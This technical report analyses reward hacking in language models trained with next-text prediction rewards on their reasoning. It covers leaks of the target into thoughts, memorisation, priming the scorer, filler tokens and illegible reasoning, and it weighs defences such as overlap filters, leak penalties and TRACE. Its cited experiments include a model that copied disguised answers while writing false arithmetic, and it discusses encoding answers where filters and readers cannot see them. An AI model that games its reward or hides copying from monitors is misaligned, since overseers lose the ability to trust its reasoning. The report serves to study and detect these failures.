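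$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lift}] = D\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X)\big) + I(Y; Z \mid X) - \mathbb{E}_Z\, D\big(q_Z \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid X, Z)\big)$$

The new term, I(Y; Z | X), is the mutual information between the thought and the target given the context. It measures, in nats, how much the thought reveals on average about the target beyond what the context already does. Without a leak, the term is zero and the formula reduces to the earlier one. With a complete leak, it equals the entropy of q, which is 0.673 nats for the share price. Adding the scorer's error of 0.020 gives 0.693, or ln 2, which is the upper limit when the word's no-thought probability is one half. The leaking policy can earn about 34 times as much reward as the best policy without a leak.

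Whether the extra term is a sign of cheating depends on where the information came from. Ranard's forecasters read more of each paper than the scorer did, so their forecasts could carry information that the scorer's context lacked. Ranard describes the aim as roughly to maximise this mutual information.

A developer could test for leaks by inserting random digits into documents and using them as targets. The digits would have to be new each time, or the policy could memorise them. If the scorer gives every digit a probability of 0.1, its error is zero, so by the formula, thoughts written without access to the digits cannot have a positive average lift. A clearly positive average would then mean that the digits were reaching the thoughts.

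### Thoughts written with the answer in view

Some training methods deliberately show the model the target. When a model gets a problem wrong, *STaR* (2022), the forerunner of Quiet-STaR, gives it the correct answer and has it write a rationale for that answer, a step called rationalisation. The model then trains on these rationales along with its own correct solutions. This improved its results on symbolic and natural-language reasoning. But where guessing often succeeds, as with yes-or-no questions, the method collected many poor rationales, and the paper leaves open how to filter them out.

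*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* measures how training on such rationales affects a model. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to the same 935 mathematics problems with and without seeing the answer. The researchers kept only solutions that reached the correct answer and trained the original model on each set separately. They also tried showing the answer with gentler instructions.

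| Solutions used for training | Accuracy on MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 95.2 |
| Written without the answer | 95.1 |
| Answer shown, with a request to reach it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with a request to derive first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with either of two neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |

On harder problems from the AIME competition, the request to reach the answer lowered the score by 27.2 points. The answer-aware solutions were shorter, but length doesn't explain the drop, because cutting the others to the same length still gave 95.0 percent on MATH-500.

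The table shows that seeing the answer did little damage by itself. Most of the damage came from the request to work towards the answer. A reward for making the target probable also encourages working towards it, so a policy that could see the target while training on the lift would probably learn to do this, although this experiment did not test that.

The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4 percent of the answer-aware solutions, compared with 26.6 percent of the others. The model trained on answer-aware solutions also tended to state the answer early on new problems. It failed to produce any answer on 7.4 percent of them, compared with 0.4 percent for the other model.

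Checking the final answer cannot catch any of this, because every solution in the training data was correct. The same happened with code, where training on reasoning attached to programs that passed their tests lowered a model's score on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, from 68.3 to 58.8 percent. Even STaR's more limited rationalisation, which shows the answer only for failed problems, lowered performance by 4.0 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science did not fall, probably because those tests require less derivation.

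### Inferring thoughts from the text that follows

Ruan and colleagues also write thoughts with the target in view, but their method for self-improvement, BoLT, corrects for it. Their 1.1-billion-parameter model reads a passage and writes four possible thoughts that might have led to it. The program then picks one at random in proportion to a weight. In the notation used here, the weight is

$$w = \frac{p(Z \mid X)\; p(Y \mid X, Z)}{g(Z \mid X, Y)}$$

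where g is the probability that the model writes the thought when it can see the target, and p(Z | X) is the probability that it writes the same thought from the context alone. A thought scores well if it predicts the target and the model could plausibly have written it unaided.

Suppose the model would write "The answer is 408" with probability 0.5 when it can see the answer and 0.02 when it can't. The scorer then gives "408" a probability of 0.999, so the weight is 0.02 × 0.999 / 0.5, or 0.04. Suppose it would write the worked multiplication with probability 0.3 in either case, and the scorer gives "408" a probability of 0.90. The weight is then 0.90. If one of each were competing, the program would pick the multiplication 96 percent of the time. (The probabilities are again invented.)

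Taking logarithms shows the connection with the lift:

$$\log w = \log p(Y \mid X, Z) - \log \frac{g(Z \mid X, Y)}{p(Z \mid X)}$$

The last term penalizes a thought for being more probable when the model has seen the target than when it hasn't. On average, this penalty is at least the mutual information I(Y; Z | X), so subtracting it from the lift restores the upper bound that applies when the model hasn't seen the target.

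The correction can fail. With only four samples, all four may be copies, and the program must still choose one. The estimate of p(Z | X) also comes from a model that has trained on earlier thoughts. If many of those thoughts stated the answer early, the model may learn to state it without being shown it, which would shrink the penalty for copying.

BoLT did improve results. Ruan and colleagues first trained the model on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, then had it write its own thoughts for a separate corpus of 1.92 billion tokens. Its MATH score rose over three rounds of this. The model solved the test problems without seeing their answers, so it must have learned something it could use from the question alone.

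These gains and Qwen3-8B's losses come from different comparisons. Ruan and colleagues compared inferred thoughts with raw text and paraphrases, while the Qwen3-8B experiment compared thoughts written with and without the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Training on answer-aware solutions raised that model's MATH-500 score from 79.6 to 82.4 percent, while training on solutions written without the answer raised it to 89.7 percent. The instructions in the two studies also differed, since asking GPT-4o-mini for the missing steps is closer to the request to derive first.

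### Memory, repeated text and faulty masking

A policy that was trained on a document may be able to reproduce the target even when its prompt contains only the context. Its parameters depend on the target, so its thought does too, and the independence condition fails.

Reinforcement learning can itself create such memories. If a thought leads to a correct guess of the next word on the first pass through a document, the update makes the same guess more likely after the same context. On a second pass, a correct guess may come from memory instead of prediction. Developers often repeat text when they have little of it. In one control run, Ruan and colleagues made about 16 passes over the same corpus.

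The reward a policy can get from a memorised target depends on the scorer. If the policy and scorer are the same network, memorising the text also raises its probability without a thought. Once that probability reaches 0.90, a thought can add at most about 0.11 nats. The policy can still gain more on text that the network recalls only after a reminder, such as a thought that names the book. If the scorer is a separate network that was never trained on the document, the policy's memorising does not raise the no-thought probability, so the policy can still earn the full 3.91 nats for "408".

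Memorisation can't be sharply separated from knowledge, since a policy also relies on memory to complete "The capital of France is". A reasonable test is whether the thought would help predict other documents that the policy wasn't trained on.

The context may also contain the target, as when an abstract gives a result that the paper later derives. Strictly, this isn't a leak, because the thought still depends only on the context and the honest ceiling still holds, but that ceiling may be high. If a number in the heading is the answer and the scorer doesn't predict it, a thought that points to the number corrects a large error and produces a large lift without any work on the problem.

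*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* shows that reinforcement learning finds this shortcut. The researchers placed the correct answer before each mathematics question, disguised as a problem number, and rewarded correct final answers. Qwen2.5-3B learned to copy the number, and the model failed when they removed or changed the number. Its reasoning still looked like mathematics. In one example about arranging books on a shelf, it wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 is 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the correct answer it had been shown. The experiment rewarded correct answers rather than prediction of later text, so it demonstrates copying under a related reward. A reward based on lift would also miss the copying if the scorer accepted the false product.

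Faulty masking is a programming error that lets the policy read ahead. Quiet-STaR is exposed to this because it writes all its thoughts in parallel, with the rest of the document already in memory. If its mask were off by one token, the policy could read the first word each thought was supposed to help predict. RLP gives the policy only the text before the target, so a similar error could only come from cutting the document in the wrong place. The designs make these failures possible, but neither group observed them. A developer can check for them by changing the text that should be hidden and generating the thought again with the same random seed. The thought should stay the same, apart from the effects of small numerical differences between runs.

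### Hiding the target and removing duplicates

Hiding the target from the policy is the simplest defence. If the policy has no other access to the target, its reward is again limited to what it can earn by honest prediction. Hiding the target also did little harm to accuracy in the experiments with Qwen3-8B, where training on solutions written without the answer gave 95.1 percent on MATH-500, against 90.8 percent for the solutions supplied with the dataset. However, a policy that never solves the hardest problems unaided produces no correct solutions to learn from, which is why STaR shows it the answer. If a developer also has to show the answer, asking the model to derive a solution first avoids most of the damage.

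A policy can still remember a target that is hidden from it. Removing duplicate documents helps, because a policy trained on one copy can otherwise reproduce it when predicting the next. But developers can only deduplicate text they control, so this doesn't remove what the policy memorized in pretraining. It can also miss a famous passage quoted in otherwise different documents. Removing every recurring expression would go too far, since standard formulas recur for good reasons.

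New text gives stronger protection. Ranard drew equations from recent papers partly to avoid material the models had already seen. But a new paper can repeat an old result, and it is no longer new to a model that has trained on it.

### Filters that compare the thought with the target

An overlap filter rejects a thought if it shares a word, or a run of several words, with the target. The filter takes little compute and catches the crudest copies, such as "The answer is 408". But it would also reject "340 + 68 = 408", because a correct prediction has to state the target. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, at least 918 of the 935 solutions written without access to the answer contained it in their reasoning, so a filter that rejected any mention of the answer would have discarded about 98 percent of them. The filter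 would be even less useful for RLP, whose target is a single token, because a thought of up to 2,048 tokens will often contain a common word by chance.

Overlap filters also miss paraphrase. "Four hundred and eight" shares no characters with "408", but a scorer can easily convert one to the other. Ranard's toy equations show how well an inexact copy can work. When the target was X + B + A and the forecast was X + A + B, the scorer gave the final symbol a probability of 0.857 once it had passed the mismatch, compared with 0.033 when the forecast was empty. A filter that looks for long shared runs may pass a reordered equation, whether it is an honest forecast or a disguised copy.

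In a test on reasoning about code, a word-for-word fragment of the reference program appeared early in 13.0 percent of the cases written with knowledge of the answer, against 1.3 percent of those written without it. Such a fragment is good evidence of a leak, but a filter that looked only for these fragments would have missed 87 percent of the cases written with knowledge of the answer.

The filter can instead look at where the answer appears. Rejecting mathematics solutions that state the answer in their first fifth would remove almost half of the answer-aware solutions, but also more than a quarter of the honest ones. It would also leave some of the damage, since a model trained only on answer-aware solutions that stated the answer later scored 86.2 percent, compared with 94.8 percent for one trained on honest solutions to the same problems. A model trained on the solutions that stated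 the answer early scored 64.2 percent. Removing the single line where each of these solutions first stated the answer, typically about 1.4 percent of its text, raised the score to 88.8 percent.

A policy could also encode the target in a form that the scorer can use but that neither a filter nor a human reader would recognise. An overlap filter increases the incentive to do this, since disguising a copy gains nothing when a plain one earns the full reward. The evidence for such encoding is indirect. The models that copied problem numbers disguised where their answers came from but stated the answers openly. Ranard notes that his controls do not cover strings written to exploit peculiarities of the scorer.

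### A penalty for too large a lift

A designer can ignore the wording and look at how far the target's probability rises. In April 2026, *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* introduced a penalty of this kind for a model that rewrites questions:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}$$

R_acc is 1 if a second model answers the rewritten question correctly and 0 otherwise. R_leak is 1 if the rewriting makes the correct answer suspiciously easy to predict. With x for the original question, x′ for the rewritten one and y* for the correct answer, it is

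$$R_{\text{leak}} = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x') + \varepsilon} > \tau\right]$$

PPL is the perplexity, τ is a threshold, λ sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant. Without ε, the ratio is the exponential of the lift per token, so the penalty applies when the lift per token exceeds ln τ, the outcome that a lift reward encourages.

No single threshold works well for thoughts. Without a thought, the perplexity of "408" is 50. The ratio is 45 after a thought that works through the multiplication and almost 50 after one that copies the target, so only a threshold between those values would separate them. That threshold would never catch a leak on an easier target with a no-thought probability of 0.5, because the no-thought perplexity is 2 and the ratio can't exceed 2.

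Subtracting the penalty from a lift would also encourage partial leaks. Suppose the threshold is 30 and the policy can see the answer. After the thought "either 408 or 409", the scorer might assign "408" a probability of 0.5, for a ratio of 25. The thought would earn 3.2 nats and avoid the penalty.

Even in its original setting, the penalty has to be large enough. If λ were 0.5, a rewritten question that gave away the answer and guaranteed success would earn 0.5, while one that didn't give it away and led to a correct answer 40 percent of the time would earn only 0.4 on average. The rewriting model isn't given the answer, so it can include the answer only by solving the problem itself, which this report calls copying rather than leakage.

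The 4-billion-parameter rewriter raised the average score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct over seven benchmarks from 54.06 to 57.40, although it had never trained with that model. These gains alone do not show that the penalty kept answers out of the rewrites. Without rewriting, Qwen3-1.7B scored 64.2 percent on MATH-500, close to the much larger Llama model's 64.6 percent. The rewriter is a bigger relative of the Qwen model, so it may be better at math than the Llama model and could raise scores by solving part of the problem.

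### Cutting the thought short

A policy that has the answer from the start doesn't need its own reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, published in October 2025, uses this to detect reward hacking. Its method, TRACE, cuts a finished chain of thought at several points and inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, which forces the model to answer. For math problems, TRACE samples five answers at each cut and records how many earn the reward. It then plots this success rate against the fraction of the reasoning kept. The area under the curve is the TRACE score, and a high score means that the model could earn the reward early. TRACE flags a response if its score exceeds the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

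The same idea works with the lift. In this invented example, the copying thought states the answer at once and continues with padding:

| Share of the thought kept | Lift of the worked multiplication (nats) | Lift of the early copy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.41 | 3.91 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 3.91 |
| 75% | 2.71 | 3.91 |
| 100% | 3.81 | 3.91 |
| Average | 2.00 | 3.91 |

The final lifts are almost equal, but the averages differ by nearly a factor of two.

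TRACE worked well on the disguised problem numbers. The researchers measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. In mathematics, TRACE reached nearly 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. In a programming version of the task, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1. The researchers had planted all of these loopholes, so the results are weaker evidence about leaks that arise by accident.

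TRACE shortens a thought and tests whether the policy can still give the answer. For a prediction reward, a version that used only a separate scorer's lift would miss a policy that has memorised the target but states it only after some plausible working. The scorer would get nothing useful until the last line, so the thought would look honest, even though the policy could give the answer after any cut.

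An early answer doesn't prove a leak either, because some problems are easy and a model often writes down a correct guess before checking it. On the problems where Qwen3-8B stated the answer early when it could see the answer, it also did so 48.9 percent of the time when it couldn't. The threshold can also go out of date. A policy that learns to multiply in fewer steps will reach the answer sooner, so its score will rise even though it has copied nothing.

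TRACE also requires the model to write reasoning that can be cut short. In the programming experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to exploit a faulty reward without writing any reasoning, so the researchers could not apply TRACE to it. Log-probability rewards on long answers produced thoughts of only ten tokens, which would leave little to cut. And if a developer used the TRACE score as a penalty in training, the policy could lower the score by answering badly whenever its reasoning was cut short.

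A developer who suspects a particular leak can test for it more directly by substitution. To label the hacks in their mathematics data, the researchers replaced the disguised answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. A developer can do the same with an ordinary document by changing an earlier mention of the target and checking whether the thought changes with it. This gives clear evidence of copying, but only for a source the developer already knows about.

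## Raising the score without predicting anything

A substitution test detects a thought that copies the target from somewhere else, but it misses a thought that never refers to the target and can still raise the score by priming. Suppose the scorer gives "408" a probability of 0.02, other three-digit numbers a total of 0.38, and words and symbols 0.60. The thought "a three-digit number follows" might move all of the probability onto three-digit numbers. If their proportions stay the same, each becomes 2.5 times as probable, and "408" rises to 0.05. The thought then earns ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats, whichever three-digit number is the target.

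The upper bound on the average lift includes the scorer's errors about format and style, so it allows for gains from priming. Priming is probably also easier to learn than reasoning. The same priming sentence can work in thousands of documents, so the updates from all of them strengthen the same words, while every multiplication needs its own steps.

Remarks about format are one of several ways to prime a scorer. Repeating nearby text makes its symbols and names more probable, which helps because they often recur. A comment on style narrows the choice of words, as in the RLP thought about the ornament competition, which included a remark that the tone should stay neutral. Extra tokens can also raise the score regardless of their content.

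A developer could measure priming by swapping thoughts between documents. If a thought written for one news report helps just as much with another, its gain does not come from anything specific to either report. The documents would have to be of the same kind, because a remark about news style would not help predict a proof.

### Ranard's benchmark

Ranard instead built a series of controls that imitate priming. The benchmark consists of 1,363 equation endings from 138 recent papers in quantum physics, high-energy theory and mathematical physics. Scripts selected the papers and cut the equations before any scoring, taking at most ten equations from each paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 nano and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 forecast the endings, with instructions to write only the continuation. The scorers were Qwen3-8B and Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them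 for each token.

The score is clipped, so any token log-probability below −2 counts as −2. This floor also weakens priming. In the toy sum X + A + B, it removed about two-thirds of the gain from the general sentence about sums, but only about half of the gain from the exact forecast. One likely reason is that a general remark often makes a nearly impossible token just unlikely. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1 increases its log-probability by 4.6 nats but doesn't change the clipped score, because both probabilities are below the floor of about 0.14.

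The toy result did not depend on the order of the symbols. With X + B + A as the target, the general sentence gained 0.39 nats with the floor, and the partly wrong forecast X + Y gained 0.72. Kimi K2.6 also ranked the general sentence below every forecast and above the empty one.

The next table gives each model's average lead on the real equations over a control, in nats per token. In the control, the scorer reads a similar amount of the paper instead of a forecast. Standard errors are about 0.006.

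| Forecaster | Reasoning setting | Qwen3-8B | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.201 | 0.170 |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 0.197 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 0.191 | 0.158 |
| Opus 4.7 | Medium | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| Opus 4.7 | Low | 0.178 | 0.146 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | High | 0.108 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Medium | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | Low | 0.080 | 0.049 |

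Both scorers ranked the nine settings in the same order, so the ranking is unlikely to come from a quirk of one scorer. Their agreement is weaker evidence against priming, because a remark like the one about sums raises the score from both.

### The ladder of controls

Ranard then used Qwen3-8B as the scorer to compare forecasts from GPT-5.5, at its high reasoning setting, with progressively stronger controls. The starting point is an empty frame, which has the usual two copies of the equation but no forecast in the first.

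| What the scorer has to work with | Gain over the empty frame | Lead of GPT-5.5's forecast | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty frame | 0 | 0.298 | 731 |
| Equal context | 0.096 | 0.202 | 731 |
| Triple context | 0.164 | 0.134 | 731 |
| Context only, after fine-tuning the scorer | 0.200 | 0.082 | 220 |
| GPT-5.5's forecast | 0.298 | – | 731 |
| True ending | 0.569 | −0.271 | 731 |

"Equal context" is the stretch of paper just before the equation, as long as the ending plus 40 characters. This control imitates a policy that fills its forecast with nearby text, but under more favorable conditions, because the scorer reads the paper and the start of the equation directly, without the frame. In a pilot test, Ranard pasted the same text into the frame in place of a forecast, and it did no better than an empty frame. A policy that copied context into its forecast would therefore probably gain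 much less than 0.096. Some of the control's gain may come from removing the awkward frame.

The averages combine very different results for different equations. One paper lists a family of expressions called Jack polynomials, and the hidden ending completes one and goes on to the next. GPT-5.5, at its medium setting, wrote the next polynomial almost exactly and scored −0.231, against −0.316 for equal context. GPT-5.4 nano, at its low setting, repeated the previous polynomial and scored −0.374, barely above the empty frame's −0.402. In another paper, GPT-5.5 captured the general shape of a derivation and beat the empty frame by 0.288, but equal context beat it by 0.321. The context probably helped so much because the ending reused expressions from the preceding lines.

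The fine-tuned scorer is the strictest control. Ranard trained Qwen3-8B to improve the clipped score on prompts that contained context but no forecast, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The test equations came from other papers. The argument for this control is that fine-tuning is usually far more flexible than a priming phrase, because it changes the scorer's parameters and the phrase changes only its input. If fine-tuning raises the score less than a forecast does, a short phrase that only primes the scorer should also raise it less.

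GPT-5.5's forecasts still beat the fine-tuned scorer by 0.082 nats per token, about six times the standard error. Their lead over equal context was 0.202, so fine-tuning closed roughly 60 percent of the gap. This comparison is approximate because the two leads come from different sets of equations. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did not beat the fine-tuned scorer. Ranard gives no figure for them, but the result is unsurprising because fine-tuning beat equal context by about 0.10 to 0.12, while GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts beat it by at most 0.108.

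GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts still contained useful information, because they helped the untuned scorer more than an equal amount of context did. The result matters more for training, where a weak policy could earn about as much reward from a phrase as from honest forecasts if the phrase primed the scorer as well as fine-tuning does. A strong policy would have more to gain from forecasting. Most policies in published experiments with prediction rewards are small, so GPT-5.4 nano's result may be the more relevant one.

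A policy gets the highest score it can in practice by stating the true ending. Ranard argues that a phrase with no information about a particular equation should not come close to that score across many different endings.

### Longer passages

The forecasts were much less useful on longer stretches of text. For this test, Ranard split 40 papers at 661 points between paragraphs or blocks and asked the models to forecast the next 1,800 or so characters. The scorer read 2,000 characters of the paper, then up to 1,000 characters of the forecast under the heading "Notes about what's next", then the same 2,000 characters again. In the control, it read 3,000 continuous characters. The table gives the average lead over this control for different lengths of real text scored.

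| Forecaster | First 50 tokens | First 100 | First 200 | First 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, high reasoning | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, low reasoning | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.000 | −0.002 |

The standard errors are between 0.001 and 0.004, so the differences between GPT-5.5's reasoning settings are too small to trust. The forecasts help mostly in the first half of the passage. Multiplying GPT-5.5's per-token lead at its high setting by the number of tokens gives a total lead of about 1.8 nats over the first 50 tokens, 3.8 over the first 200 and 4.4 over all 400, so the second half adds only about 0.6 nats.

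Priming is a greater danger here because genuine forecasts raise the score so little. Ranard found that a scorer trained to use context could beat the forecasts more easily here than on equations. For a fairer comparison, he also trained a scorer to use forecasts, with GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts as examples. That scorer did better, most clearly on short stretches of the target, but only with the clipped score. Ranard treats this comparison as exploratory.

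### What the controls leave open

No model was trained on the score, so the forecasters had no incentive to look for phrases that prime Qwen3-8B. The controls estimate how much such phrases might raise the score, but they don't show what a policy trained on it would find. Ranard suggests a small reinforcement-learning pilot as a next step, but nobody appears to have published one as of October 2026.

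The controls also compare priming and forecasting as alternatives, but a trained policy could combine them by writing its best forecast and adding a phrase that helps the scorer. The phrase wouldn't need to raise the score much. With Qwen3-8B as the scorer, moving GPT-5.5 from medium to high reasoning almost tripled its reasoning tokens but raised its score by only 0.004 nats per token. A phrase that added 0.01 would raise the score more than twice as much and use only a few tokens. This comparison is calculated from the published averages, and it is unknown whether such a phrase exists.

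Fine-tuning on ordinary papers also wouldn't necessarily imitate a string that looks like nonsense but makes the scorer predict equations well. Finding such strings would require optimising the forecasts directly against the scorer, which Ranard did not do.

Subtracting a control from the reward would not solve the problem either. The equal-context control has the same score for every forecast of a given equation, so it cancels in group training, as the no-thought baseline does. A developer can use it to check whether a policy earns more reward than context would, but subtracting it doesn't change the policy's incentives.

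### Gains from added tokens alone

None of these controls consists of meaningless text. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested whether such text can help a model. They gave 13 large models a question, a string of filler such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and an instruction to answer immediately. The filler was the same for every question, so it carried no information about any particular answer. Each prompt also included ten solved examples containing the filler.

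The filler often helped. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 71.8 to 81.8 percent on multiplying four-digit numbers and from 45.8 to 57.0 percent on nested arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 improved by 7.3 points on multiplication but not on nested arithmetic, and Qwen3-235B improved on neither when the filler was counting. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is unreliable. The researchers could not stop that model from writing out its reasoning in about 90 percent of its responses, and discarding those responses probably left the easier problems.

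One explanation is that the model works on the problem inside its network while it processes the filler. Results from Claude Opus 4.5 support this. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised its multiplication accuracy by 8.9 points, compared with only 1.6 points when the filler came before the question and the model could not yet have started on the problem.

Experiments on Qwen3-235B point to another cause. Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler's access to parts of the earlier text and measured multiplication accuracy and the change in the correct answer's log-probability.

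| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples, no filler | 70.3 | 0 |
| Ten examples, digits of pi | 69.8 | +0.329 |
| Ten examples, counting | 67.9 | +0.085 |
| No examples, no filler | 57.3 | 0 |
| No examples, counting | 60.9 | +0.630 |
| No examples, counting that has no access to the question | 60.7 | +0.641 |

In the last row, the network could not have worked on the question within the filler, yet almost all of the benefit remained. The filler gave no hint about format, so it must have primed the model in some more general way, perhaps by changing where its attention goes.

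Using the digits of pi as filler shows the problem with a prediction reward even more clearly. The digits raised the correct answer's log-probability by about a third of a nat (assuming natural logarithms), while accuracy fell slightly. This is probably because the filler helped most where the correct answer was very improbable. Raising a probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 nats but hardly changes how often the model is right. If that explanation is right, a floor like Ranard's would remove much of the gain, but nobody has tested this.

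Filler can also make a model answer in the wrong format. Qwen3.5-397B answered 90.6 percent of the multiplication problems correctly without filler, but none correctly when the filler was a list of animals. With that filler, it produced long outputs instead of bare numbers.

The lift compares a thought with no thought, so it includes any benefit that comes from the extra tokens alone. A better baseline would be filler of the same length as the thought. The filler's score would vary with length, so unlike the no-thought baseline, it would not cancel within a group of thoughts of different lengths. The filler would also be hard to choose, because with Qwen3.5-397B almost any thought would look good compared with a list of animals.

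It is less clear that training would teach a policy to exploit this. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with rewards for correct answers, its accuracy improved, but filler brought no lasting benefit. On 10,000 test problems, the trained model scored 73.6 percent after random numbers and 73.2 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Training it to imitate Opus 4.5's filler also failed. Prompting has therefore been shown to produce these gains in some large models, but it is only a possibility that a prediction reward would produce them too.

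### How useless phrases survive

A phrase can also become more common during training without raising the score. Caleb Biddulph argues in *Vestigial reasoning in RL* that many chain-of-thought patterns are leftovers that accompanied high rewards during training, though the model does not need them to earn those rewards.

The policy gradient can reinforce phrases that don't help because it applies the same number to every token of a thought. Suppose the best multiplications in early training happen to begin with "let me consider the structure of this problem". The updates then reinforce that opening along with the arithmetic. Once every thought in a group starts this way, the opening no longer affects which thoughts score above average, so the updates neither reinforce nor remove it.

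A whole thought can become useless in the same way. If the model learns that 17 × 24 is 408, every thought about the product earns nearly the same score, so the updates shrink towards zero. The policy may keep writing out a calculation that no longer affects its predictions.

Biddulph's main evidence comes from a model that had learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as favouring Canadians. When the trained model reasoned first, its decisions matched the rule 99.5 percent of the time. Andy Arditi forced it to decide without reasoning, and the match fell to 73.6 percent with the original instructions and 81.3 percent with instructions that asked only for a decision. Biddulph attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But a drop of 18 to 26 points is large when there are only two options, so the reasoning may still have helped the model apply the rule.

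In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on many tasks. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for correct answers on 40 reasoning tasks. To measure how much the model's answer depended on its reasoning, they cut each chain of thought off at every token and compared the answer's probability at that point with its probability after the full chain. This dependence fell during training on 19 tasks and ended close to zero on 18. Where the final reasoning was unimportant to the answer and too vague for another model to follow, training without any reasoning worked about as well. Dependence rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, presumably because the model could not do those tasks without writing out its steps.

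Those experiments rewarded correct answers. A lift reward might behave differently, because a thought that changes nothing has a lift of zero. But group training penalizes a lift of zero only if other thoughts in the group score higher. If all of them are equally useless, the policy gets no signal to stop producing them.

A commenter on Biddulph's post objected that a length penalty would probably remove useless tokens. Biddulph agreed, but warned that it could also encourage a model to pack hidden reasoning into fewer words. Yu and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by adding a reward for reasoning that the answer depends on. The model then relied more on what it wrote, and accuracy stayed about the same. Useless text can also disappear without a penalty if it does harm, as when log-probability rewards cut thoughts about proofs to around ten tokens.

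Strange text is sometimes useful. OpenAI's o3 has written phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. In a comment on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, Biddulph compares this to a language that drifts because nothing holds it in place. But in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose (2025) found that the model QwQ gave 36 percent more wrong answers when he cut its reasoning at the point where it became illegible. Jose suggests that odd tokens may help as filler does, by giving the network more steps in which to compute. The cut also removed everything after the first illegible passage, including any ordinary reasoning, so that loss may have caused some of the extra errors. Deleting only the illegible passages would be a cleaner test.

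## What the scorer sees, and whether it learns

Useless thoughts can survive in training partly because the scorer usually receives the original context along with the thought. If the scorer can predict the target from the context, the thought hardly affects the reward, whatever it contains. A designer can create a bottleneck by hiding the context from the scorer, so that any information about the target has to pass through the thought. The designer also has to decide which model does the scoring and whether training changes it.

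### Why hide the context

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BOW*, work through an extreme case in which the scorer already predicts as well as the context allows. The policy writes its thought from the same context, so the thought cannot add anything:

$$p(Y \mid X, Z) = p(Y \mid X)$$

Every thought then earns the same reward, and the average update to the thoughts is zero, as it is for a constant baseline. Ordinary training doesn't reach this limit, because real scorers make errors and the lift rewards thoughts that correct them. But the limit implies that the signal fades as the scorer gets better at predicting without the thoughts.

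Rewarding a stated answer, as RPT does, has a similar problem. If the answer comes to depend only on the context, the thought no longer affects the reward, and training can keep improving the answers without the thoughts contributing anything.

With a bottleneck, the scorer predicts from p(Y | Z) alone. Shen and colleagues describe what the thought can lose with an identity:

$$I(Y; X \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) - H(Y \mid X)$$

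The left side is the information about the target that is in the context but missing from the thought. H(Y | X) is a property of the text, so training cannot change it, and a thought that leaves less uncertainty about the target is also missing less of this information. If the scorer is well calibrated and the reward is the log-probability, training pushes the amount of missing information towards zero.

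### BOW

BOW (bottlenecked next word exploration) appeared in June 2025. The policy reads the beginning of a story and describes what the next word could be. A frozen scorer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reads only this description and predicts the word.

BOW's basic reward is the probability of the real word's first token, not its logarithm, so the proof above applies only loosely. The program also smooths the scorer's probabilities with a temperature of 5, so a token that was 32 times as probable as another becomes twice as probable. If the real token is not among the scorer's top 100, the reward is zero.

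A reward based on plain probability encourages blunt guessing, as in the share-price example. Shen and colleagues wanted to stop the policy from always naming a few specific words, so they added a penalty:

$$R = p(Y \mid Z) - 0.1 \sum_w \big|\, p(w \mid Z) - p(w \mid X) \,\big|$$

The sum runs over the 100 tokens to which the scorer assigns the highest probability given the real context. A thought therefore loses reward if it leads the scorer to a different prediction from the one the real context produces.

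The penalty also applies to useful insights. Suppose the scorer gives "408" a probability of 0.02 from the context and 0.90 after the worked multiplication, and the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. Ignoring the smoothing, the absolute differences add up to 1.76 and the penalty is 0.18. The multiplication still earns 0.72, but the penalty could cancel a small improvement.

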